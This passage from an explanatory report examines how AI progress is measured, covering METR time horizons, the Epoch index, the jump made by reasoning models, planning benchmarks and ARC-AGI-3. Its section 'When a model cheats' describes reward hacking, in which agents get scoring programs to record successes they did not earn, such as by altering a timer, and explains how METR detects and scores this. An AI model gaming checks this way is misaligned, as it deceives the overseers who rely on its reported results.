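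Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. When METR raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the next generation of models was soon too capable to measure precisely even with the added tasks. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR stressed, in a post that Lee quotes, that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

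The data on how long these tasks take people is also weak. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the rest were estimates. If an expert guesses 16 hours for a task that would take eight, a model that solves it appears twice as capable as it is.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning about values above 16 hours. METR had anticipated this problem in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), which explains that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less and that much longer tasks were now needed.

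Between May and November, forecasters who wanted a figure for newer models had to infer it from other tests. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) describes a rule of thumb that about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates assume that the earlier relationship between index scores and horizons still holds at task lengths where nobody had tested it.

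### When a model cheats

METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol three time horizons instead of one, because the result depended on how METR scored the model's cheating. In this field, cheating usually means reward hacking, in which an agent gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the work. For example, an agent that has to speed up a program might alter the timer.

When a model cheats during a run, METR can count the run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. This choice can affect the estimate more than anything else in the calculation if the model often cheats on long tasks, but it makes little difference if the model seldom cheats.

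In a hypothetical example, a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves eight legitimately, fails six and cheats on six. The steepness of its curve is 0.4, and these tasks alone determine its horizon.

| How the six cheating runs count | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 8 of 20 (40%) | about 8 hours |
| Left out | 8 of 14 (57%) | about 26 hours |
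| As successes | 14 of 20 (70%) | about 70 hours |

Each of these choices can bias the estimate. If cheating counts as failure, the model gets no credit for tasks it cheated on but could have solved honestly. If it counts as success, the horizon partly measures skill at exploiting the scoring program. Leaving the runs out could make the remaining set of tasks too easy, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest.

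METR normally uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide the final scores. A rise in cheating from one model to the next could therefore create or hide a jump on the chart.

### Criticisms of the level

Most criticisms of the method concern how long the horizons are. If the human completion times are all off by the same factor, every model's horizon is off by that factor too. On a logarithmic chart, this moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

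METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a handful of attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, and the models' confidence intervals became 14% wider. If every human time were wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual testers typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 either way. A measured horizon of five hours could then be anywhere from about two hours to more than eleven.

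METR estimates how long a task takes humans by averaging only the successful attempts, but people who failed might have needed much longer to finish. Accounting for failed attempts increases the estimated human completion times and raises the models' time horizons by 28–47%.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these variations. The analysis is a blog post, and AI wrote nearly all of its code, which ErnestScribbler has published for others to check. But its main result is what we would expect mathematically from errors that affect all tasks alike.

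When growth is fast, errors in the measured task length also correspond to fairly short delays. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress. Naam mentions an estimate that the newcomers METR times take up to ten times as long as experts in the particular field. Even that gap would amount to only about a year of progress, provided it stays constant. Naam argues, based on figures from inside OpenAI and Google, that the gap between METR's measurements and real work is growing, and a growing gap would affect the estimated growth rate.

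In *Against the METR graph*, an essay published in Transformer, Nathan Witkin criticizes the work more broadly. He calls METR's tasks contrived and its human testers a small, biased sample of the researchers' peers, and he concludes that the results say almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Much of his case about the tasks comes from METR's own paper, which lists ways they differ from real work. A program must be able to score every answer, which limits how open-ended a task can be. No task involves cooperating or competing with others. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes.

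The complaint about the testers mainly affects the estimated length of the time horizons, more than their growth rate. If METR had timed slower people, every task would count as longer and every model's horizon would be higher. AI would therefore look worse if the testers were unusually able, and better if they worked slowly because they were unfamiliar with the tasks or unmotivated.

The complaint about realism is more serious because it concerns what the horizon measures. METR accepts much of it. It says its tasks are cleaner than most economically valuable work, that agents did worse on the messier ones, and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. But Witkin's conclusion goes too far. Well-specified software tasks are a real part of many people's jobs, and steady growth on them is evidence about that part, even if it leaves open how much AI will improve at the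 rest.

### Criticisms of the growth rate

An error changes the doubling time only if it affects short and long tasks differently, or older and newer models.

The choice of tasks affects the estimated doubling time. GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 were 5.7 doublings apart on the original suite and 6.5 apart on Time Horizon 1.1. Because their release dates were unchanged, the implied doubling time fell from 172 days to 151. METR's full calculation for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, as the horizons of two GPT-4 versions dropped by 35% and 57% while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Neither suite is the correct one, and the 34-day gap between METR's two full estimates is a reasonable indication of how much the choice matters.

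The difference between the two suites' doubling times can be meaningful even though the newer one, 131 days, lies within the original suite's published interval. The published intervals describe how much the result might vary if METR drew a completely new set of tasks, but the two suites share most of their tasks.

METR also changed the software that runs the tests. It ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new systems, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better on the old one. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes on the old system to 6.0 on the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. On the new suite, three models had nearly identical horizons with both systems. The software change therefore explains little of the faster growth, though it can affect individual models' results.

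ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short compared with those for short tasks. This bias could change the doubling time, but it can't be tested without more data from METR.

To estimate the likely size of the effect, suppose METR's times for one-minute tasks are right, but an ordinary professional would need 16 hours for a task that METR records as eight, and the error grows steadily in between. One minute and eight hours are about nine doublings apart on METR's scale, and would be about ten on the corrected one. The horizon would then have grown about 11% faster than METR reports, doubling every 118 days rather than every 131. METR's growth rate would instead be too high if the people who took on long tasks were less suited to them or worked on them less efficiently.

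Nguyen and Fithian question a different assumption in METR's formula, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced that straight-line relationship with a flexible curve by changing the term log₂ *t* to a function *f*(log₂ *t*), which could rise faster in some places than in others but never fall. They fitted the curve to results from 26 models on the 228 tasks.

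The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for AI systems than one that takes a few minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To test the flexible curve, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to part of the data and predicted the rest. Its predictions were better overall than the straight-line version's, and the estimated horizons changed most for the AI models where the predictions improved most. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The fitting does not use release dates, so the pattern over time comes from the data rather than from an assumption in the formula.

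Their result does mean that a forecaster who treats every doubling as an equal step in ability will misjudge the period when models were passing through the flat stretch, which includes GPT-4 and its immediate successors. Lewis objected in principle that no scale of capability has equal units, and this is a measured example. The problem is smaller for recent growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, was already past the flat stretch, so the doubling time of about 113 days from there to Opus 4.5 does not depend on it. The shape of the curve is less certain for tasks of several days, because few of them have reliable human times.

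A method called BRIDGE estimates the length of a task without timing anyone on it. It infers the task's difficulty from which models solve it and which fail, then converts the difficulty into human time. This could reduce what METR pays people to work for days on a single problem. But the conversion requires other tasks with known times, and difficulty that rises predictably with length. Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks of very different lengths within that range would be almost impossible to tell apart.

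Growth may also differ between kinds of work. METR applied its method to other fields and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The evidence for a doubling time of three to four and a half months is therefore strongest for software tasks that a program can score.

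## Have reasoning and planning improved in steps or steadily?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. They are the best recent test of whether AI improves in steps, because they introduced a new method on a known date, with more than a year of measurements before and after it. On the broadest measure, the new method produced a jump equal to roughly a year of earlier progress. Gains on that measure have since been steady, though faster than before.

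### What changed with o1

Researchers have known since 2022 that language models solve hard problems better when a prompt asks them to write out their steps. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its newest puzzle benchmark, describes how this idea moved from third-party software built around GPT-3 into OpenAI's own software, and then into the o1 model itself.

OpenAI added reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to o1's training, and the model could spend more computation on a harder problem by writing a longer chain of thought. The company kept the details secret. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested the o1 models within a week of their release and suspected that they worked like the Go program AlphaGo, with pieces of reasoning in place of moves. The extra computation made the tests more expensive. A hundred test problems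 cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $0.65 with GPT-4o, an ordinary language model.

### Epoch AI's search for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures for a change of pace:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI);
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale;
- an index of mathematics benchmarks, including competition problems and FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems;
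- an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used one line for reasoning models and a second for the rest. Others bent upwards, including a hyperbola.

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the results up to a cut-off date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more result and repeated this. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which stops frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

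The first three measures had clearly accelerated. The two separate lines predicted best across the three, with the second line starting after a one-off jump for reasoning models and rising two to three times as steeply as the first. Several upward-bending curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the study does not establish the exact growth rate. The two-line fit also benefits from hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn the second line, because no reasoning models had come out yet.

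WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the data best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

The three measures that show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

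### A jump, then a steeper slope

Epoch AI updated the ECI part of this analysis with data from 1 September 2026. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best models without extended reasoning.

At first the jump was hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. When o1-mini came out with a score of 136.6, the trend for non-reasoning models, which starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, had reached 132.6. That put o1-mini about eight months ahead of the trend, but still within the range where Epoch AI would expect the next non-reasoning record to fall. The full o1 came out in December 2024 and scored 142.7, which was well outside the expected range. It was 8.4 points above the trend, or about 16 months of progress at the earlier rate. A one-year threshold seems sensible for AI, and by that standard o1 was a jump, although OpenAI spread it over two releases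 three months apart.

The size of o1's jump depends on where the earlier trend starts. GPT-4 was far ahead of most models of its time, and the record rose by only 0.3 points in the following year. Starting the trend at GPT-4 therefore makes progress before o1 look slow and o1 look further ahead.

After the jump, the record has risen steadily. From o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 13 reasoning models set a new record. None was more than about six weeks ahead of the fitted line, and GPT-5 Pro, the furthest behind, was about eight weeks late.

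Reasoning models may not fully explain the faster progress. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later, the best score without extended reasoning rose by 11 points, nearly as fast as reasoning models have improved since. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1. The exact date is uncertain because scores from that period have wide error ranges (nine points for GPT-4), but something besides long chains of thought was probably already speeding up progress. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months.

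### Longer reasoning or stronger models?

Some developers have released versions of the same model with and without extended reasoning, which helps to separate the two effects. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, less than a month later. V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.7. Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, which score 139.0 without extended reasoning and 144.8 with it. Extended reasoning adds about six points in both cases, equal to roughly a year of progress at the older rate.

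The underlying models also improved. The Qwen version without extended reasoning scores higher than o1-preview, which came out ten months earlier and scored 135.8. Stronger models had made up for the lack of extended reasoning, at least on this average of many tests.

Progress was uneven on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles released in 2019. The solver sees a few examples of grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024. Reasoning models then made rapid progress, but according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the newest models without extended reasoning still did poorly in March 2026. For such puzzles, a larger or better-trained model does not seem to replace extended reasoning.

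The gain might also come from more computation rather than better reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study, compared models with and without extended reasoning, letting both generate the same total amount of text. The ordinary models could use theirs for many attempts at a problem, and one correct attempt counted as a success. The ordinary models matched the reasoning models on MATH-500, an established mathematics test, but fell behind on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and further behind on the 2025 edition.

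Shojaee and colleagues could not tell whether the newer problems required better reasoning or the models had seen more of the older ones during training. People scored higher on the 2025 edition than on the 2024 one, which suggests the second explanation. The comparison also overstates how well the ordinary models perform, because it counts a problem as solved if any of many attempts is right, and someone who doesn't know the answer can't always tell which attempt that is.

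### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored above the earlier trend on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which raised the question of whether the trend had steepened again. According to *Claude Mythos #3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Naam converted the result to Epoch AI's scale and concluded that Mythos had broken Anthropic's trend but not the industry's. On this reading, Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's and were now narrowly ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether the conversion was meaningful.

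His doubt is reasonable. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's figures, explains that the company's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and is only sparsely linked to the public scores. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos, which made its score less certain. When Todd examined the question in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Epoch AI had not published its own score, so he had to use outside estimates.

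In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus accepts that Mythos was close to the general trend and very good at coding. He credits much of the recent progress to code interpreters, verification software and harnesses rather than to larger models. If he is right, the gains are real but may be limited to work that software can check.

The evidence of a jump is better in cybersecurity. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend on a combination of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. On the general index, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only about two weeks ahead. These results suggest a large advance in one field without a break in the overall trend.

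### Stacking blocks

Blocksworld is a planning problem much older than language models. A hand that can hold one block at a time must rearrange stacks of blocks. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one and the goal is to swap them. The shortest plan has four steps: lift red off blue, put red on the table, pick up blue, and place blue on red. Larger problems require more care because a block can only move when nothing is on top of it.

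*PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, tests language models on such problems. The group kept running new models on 600 of them, which involve three to five blocks and need plans of 2 to 16 steps. Before o1, the best score was 62.6%, from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

Kambhampati and his colleagues argued that even this overstated the models' ability. They replaced the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words but left the problems otherwise identical. Every ordinary language model then scored below 5%. When they also supplied a translation back to the original terms, GPT-4 scored only 10%. A system that could plan should have been able to translate the problems and solve them. They concluded that language models were mostly retrieving patterns that resembled their training text.

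Valmeekam and colleagues then ran the same tests on o1-preview, which changed the picture considerably:

| Blocksworld test | Best earlier language model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 600 plain problems | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| 600 with unrelated words as names | under 5% | 52.8% |
| 600 with random strings as names | 0% | 37.3% |
| 110 plain problems needing 20 to 40 steps | not given | 23.6% |

The rise on the disguised problems is the clearest sign of a step in planning ability, because the model could not rely on familiar wording to solve them. The improvement also extended beyond stacking blocks. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a fuller study, o1-preview solved 94% of the problems in another domain and 52% of the disguised ones.

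But o1-preview was far from reliable. When Valmeekam and colleagues altered 100 problems so that no plan could work, it correctly labelled 27 as impossible but produced complete plans for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 solvable problems in about a quarter of a second each. Programs of this kind search systematically through possible sequences of actions and guarantee that their answers are correct, which o1 could not do.

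### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Apple's researchers instead tested models by making the same puzzle harder until the models failed. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255 moves and ten need 1,023. The researchers also used block stacking, a game of jumping checkers and a river-crossing puzzle.

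Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles, but reasoning models were clearly ahead on puzzles of medium difficulty. On harder puzzles, the accuracy of both groups fell to zero. As reasoning models approached that point, they began to write less, even though they were well under their length limit. Giving them the solution procedure did not help. The researchers concluded that reasoning models had not developed planning skills that carried over to harder problems.

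Lawsen found a serious mistake in the river-crossing test, described in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply he wrote largely with Claude Opus. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, so the models had failed at puzzles that can't be solved. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up study, also notes these unsolvable cases.

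Lawsen's objection to the Tower of Hanoi results is less convincing. He argued that models understood the pattern but stopped writing because the list of moves was too long. When he asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models answered correctly in most of his few trials. However, that program is a standard exercise that a model could reproduce from memory. He also calculated that the length limits left room for 12 or 13 disks, while most models had failed before nine, and he suggests that they gave up early. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with up to eight disks and ample space for the answer, and found that length limits were not the main obstacle.

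The models of early 2025 were therefore weak at long puzzles, but probably more because of execution than planning. Once a solver knows the Tower of Hanoi procedure, each move is easy, and the hard part is making hundreds of them without a mistake. Later models improved at this quickly, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in the test by Sinha and colleagues, two months after Apple's paper.

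### Language models against planning programs

As late as July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine language models with Fast Downward and concluded that the models needed help from conventional planners to perform consistently. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and later extended their study to models from 2026.

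The researchers generated 360 new problems in eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition, including deliveries, elevators and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Many were far larger than those in PlanBench. The largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks, and some plans needed more than 1,000 steps. The language models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. Each conventional planner had 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory per problem.

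The table lists the results by the models' original release dates. Scorpion Maidu is the strongest conventional planner, and new names do not affect its performance.

| System | First released | Plain problems solved | Disguised problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 205 | 152 |
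| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 2023 | 234 | 234 |

The large gap in scores is between models with and without extended reasoning. Among reasoning models, scores rise fairly steadily over 13 months. Corrêa and colleagues describe the rise from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 as a dramatic leap, but GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, and the comparison leaves out o1 and o3, which OpenAI released before GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1 was solving 157 problems before GPT-4.1 came out.

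The drop in score from disguising a problem also shrank steadily, from 41% for DeepSeek-R1 to 26% for GPT-5 and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of this improvement could still come from recall, because Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the original puzzle from its structure in four of the eight domains. In the other four, where it never did, it solved only seven fewer problems in total when they were disguised. This is strong evidence against the older claim that language models can only plan when the wording is familiar.

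Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu is narrow and uneven. It solved 44 of 45 problems about preparing sandwiches, compared with the planner's 23, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, compared with 31. Choosing the best of the three conventional planners for each domain would have solved 253 problems, more than any language model solved. The planners also run on a single processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of graphics memory. The test accepts any valid plan, and conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

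### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of games whose rules and goals the player isn't told, whereas conventional planning problems state both. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and changes only when the player acts. The player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the ARC Prize Foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

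The score rewards solving a game in few actions. If a person completes a level in *h* actions and the AI system needs *a*, the system earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above the human score. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and one that needs ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more, so a system that completes only the first level of a five-level game can earn at most a fifteenth of the points.

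The table shows scores on the private test games with ARC Prize's standard harness, alongside the models' general scores on the ECI.

| Model | Released in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 0.50% | 155.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 1.5% | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 161.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | 161.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | not in Epoch AI's data |

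Scores on one test can jump while general progress stays on trend. The ARC Prize Foundation published the first ARC-AGI-3 score in March, and its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported the July record. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose sixtyfold, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by less than seven points, about half a year of normal progress. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 came out two weeks apart and had almost the same ECI, but Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high on ARC-AGI-3.

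Scores on ARC-AGI-3 can jump partly because models tend either to understand a game or to fail at it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a frontier model works out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. A moderate improvement in working out rules can therefore turn many near-zero scores into high ones.

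### The model, the harness or the novelty?

The harness greatly affects scores. ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately simple and carries forward only the notes a model writes down. In a second test, Astra used a harness with OpenAI's memory features, which kept the model's hidden reasoning between actions and summarised long histories. Its best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and that run cost about $19,000, down from $26,000. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in this harness.

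OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the standard harness, the model lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. Once a game's history exceeded 175,000 characters, the model also lost the oldest moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

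The change of model from Sol to Astra still accounts for much of the jump. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With OpenAI's preferred settings, Sol reached 38.3% on the public games. With similar settings, Astra scored at least 96.7% on the private games, which are harder.

Strands Agents, which develops agent software, claims that its harness raised Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. Nobody has verified the result, and Strands Agents does not say which games it used. If the result held on the private games, most of the ability would already have existed in July. But a score on the public games can mean little, as the foundation showed by releasing a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

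The early scores may also be too low. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a copy of ARC Prize's announcements, says that ARC Prize changed its instructions to invite models to carry notes forward. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. Some of the rise since March could therefore come from clearer instructions, but the change would not explain gains among the later models, from Sol onwards, which all came after it.

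Novelty is the hardest part to measure. Scores on a new benchmark can start very low because developers have not prepared for its tasks, then rise quickly once they have. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its earlier puzzles, deliberately or by accident, and noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number code for colours in its chain of thought, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. Developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the ones a program can check. To limit this in ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games different from the public ones, but it cannot rule out that companies trained on games of the same general kind.

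ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in capability, but stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The reasoning criterion suggested earlier requires a single release to raise the best score from under 10% to over 80% with the harness unchanged. Astra did not meet it, since Opus 5 had already scored 30.16% in the standard harness and Astra scored 62.7%. Many news reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which appears to meet the criterion easily. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those two scores come from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison.

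## Why can small gains in reliability produce large gains in task length?

On a long task, a small difference in how often a system makes mistakes becomes a large difference in how far it gets. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. Setting this to 50% gives the number of steps that the system completes half the time:

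*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

| Step accuracy | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Steps completed half the time | Chance of finishing a 500-step project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 69 | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 138 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 | 61% |

Someone who watched only the 500-step project would see it go from nearly impossible to likely to succeed, although step accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, because that small rise removed nine out of ten mistakes. When mistakes are rare, the task length *n* is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Compounding therefore cannot turn steady progress into a jump in task length. If the error rate halves every four months, task length doubles every four months, and a sudden jump in length requires an equally sudden fall in the error rate.

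Short tests can miss this progress. Sinha and colleagues point out that each doubling of task length requires a smaller gain in step accuracy. Going from 64 steps to 128 requires a gain of about 0.54 percentage points, and going from 128 to 256 requires only about 0.27. A test with as many faulty questions as MMLU could not detect either gain.

### Do errors doom long answers?

The same formula can support a pessimistic conclusion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used it in a debate at New York University in March 2023 to argue that language models were "doomed". These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, according to his slides as quoted by PPC Land. With one fatal error per thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens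 would be correct 37% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. LeCun added in a tweet, copied in the Japanese web note *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, that training can reduce *e* but cannot eliminate the problem.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but doubts that real systems meet its two conditions: errors must be independent, and no error can be repaired. LeCun has conceded part of this. In a 2024 interview, he called independence a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

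Repairing half of its mistakes helps a system as much as making half as many. If a system makes mistakes at a rate *e* per step, and notices and fixes a fraction *r* of them, its effective error rate is *e*(1 − *r*). A system with 99% step accuracy that repairs nothing gets through 69 steps half the time. If it repairs half of its mistakes, it gets through 138, and if it repairs nine out of ten, it gets through 693, as many as a system with 99.9% accuracy and no repair. Developers can therefore make longer tasks feasible by improving how agents check their work, even if individual steps get no more accurate.

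Agents seem to have become better at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), an updated version of METR's original paper, compared 31 failed runs by an agent based on a 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 runs by a newer agent. The newer agent was much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while the older one tended to repeat the action that had failed. The newer agent still struggled when the task gave no clear feedback.

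The reply to LeCun therefore holds only when mistakes can be noticed and undone. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and correct the line. The engineer who moved the shop's accounts found the one-hour error by comparing the two databases, but no comparison would have helped if she had already deleted the old one. LeCun's formula does not prove that long answers must go wrong, but it is still a fair description of tasks in which nothing reveals a mistake or nobody can undo it.

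### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An error rate can also rise during a task, as Sinha and colleagues found in their experiment with running totals. If Qwen3-32B had maintained even 99% accuracy on each turn, its chance of a perfect run would have taken about 69 turns to fall to half, but it took fewer than 15.

The growing amount of text might have caused the decline by confusing the model, or the model's earlier mistakes in that text might have made new ones more likely. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation record with sets of answers in which a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

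Both causes mattered. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than on the first turn even after a flawless record, and it fell further as the researchers inserted more errors. They call this second effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that developers train language models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which after a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

Larger models overcame the problem of length but not self-conditioning, in which earlier errors in the record make later ones more likely. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in the network) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free record, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy. Extended reasoning removed this effect. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong.

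Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards correct results rather than likely continuations, and the second is that reasoning models work through each turn afresh without looking back at their earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models without extended reasoning, which gives the second reason some support. Prompting models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

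Reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single turn. The researchers measured the longest sum that each model got right at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, completed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the simple formula, R1's effective error rate was at least 25 times lower than V3's, and GPT-5 made no more than one unrepaired mistake in about 9,750 steps. The increase in length from V3 to R1 thus came from an equally large drop in errors, which a new training method produced within a month.

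The experiment is much simpler than real work. Each problem has one correct procedure, and an agent with a calculator would hardly need to reason. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks. But they also found self-conditioning in agents on three more realistic benchmarks, including one about online shopping.

In other controlled tests, the error rate per step often stays constant. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the number of steps in several artificial tasks and recorded 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the results best fit a curve in which each extra step cuts the chance of success by the same proportion. In the rest, performance held up until the task reached a critical length and then dropped sharply. The type of task affected the rate of decline almost as much as the choice of model, so no single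 error rate describes a model across tasks.

### A half-life for AI agents

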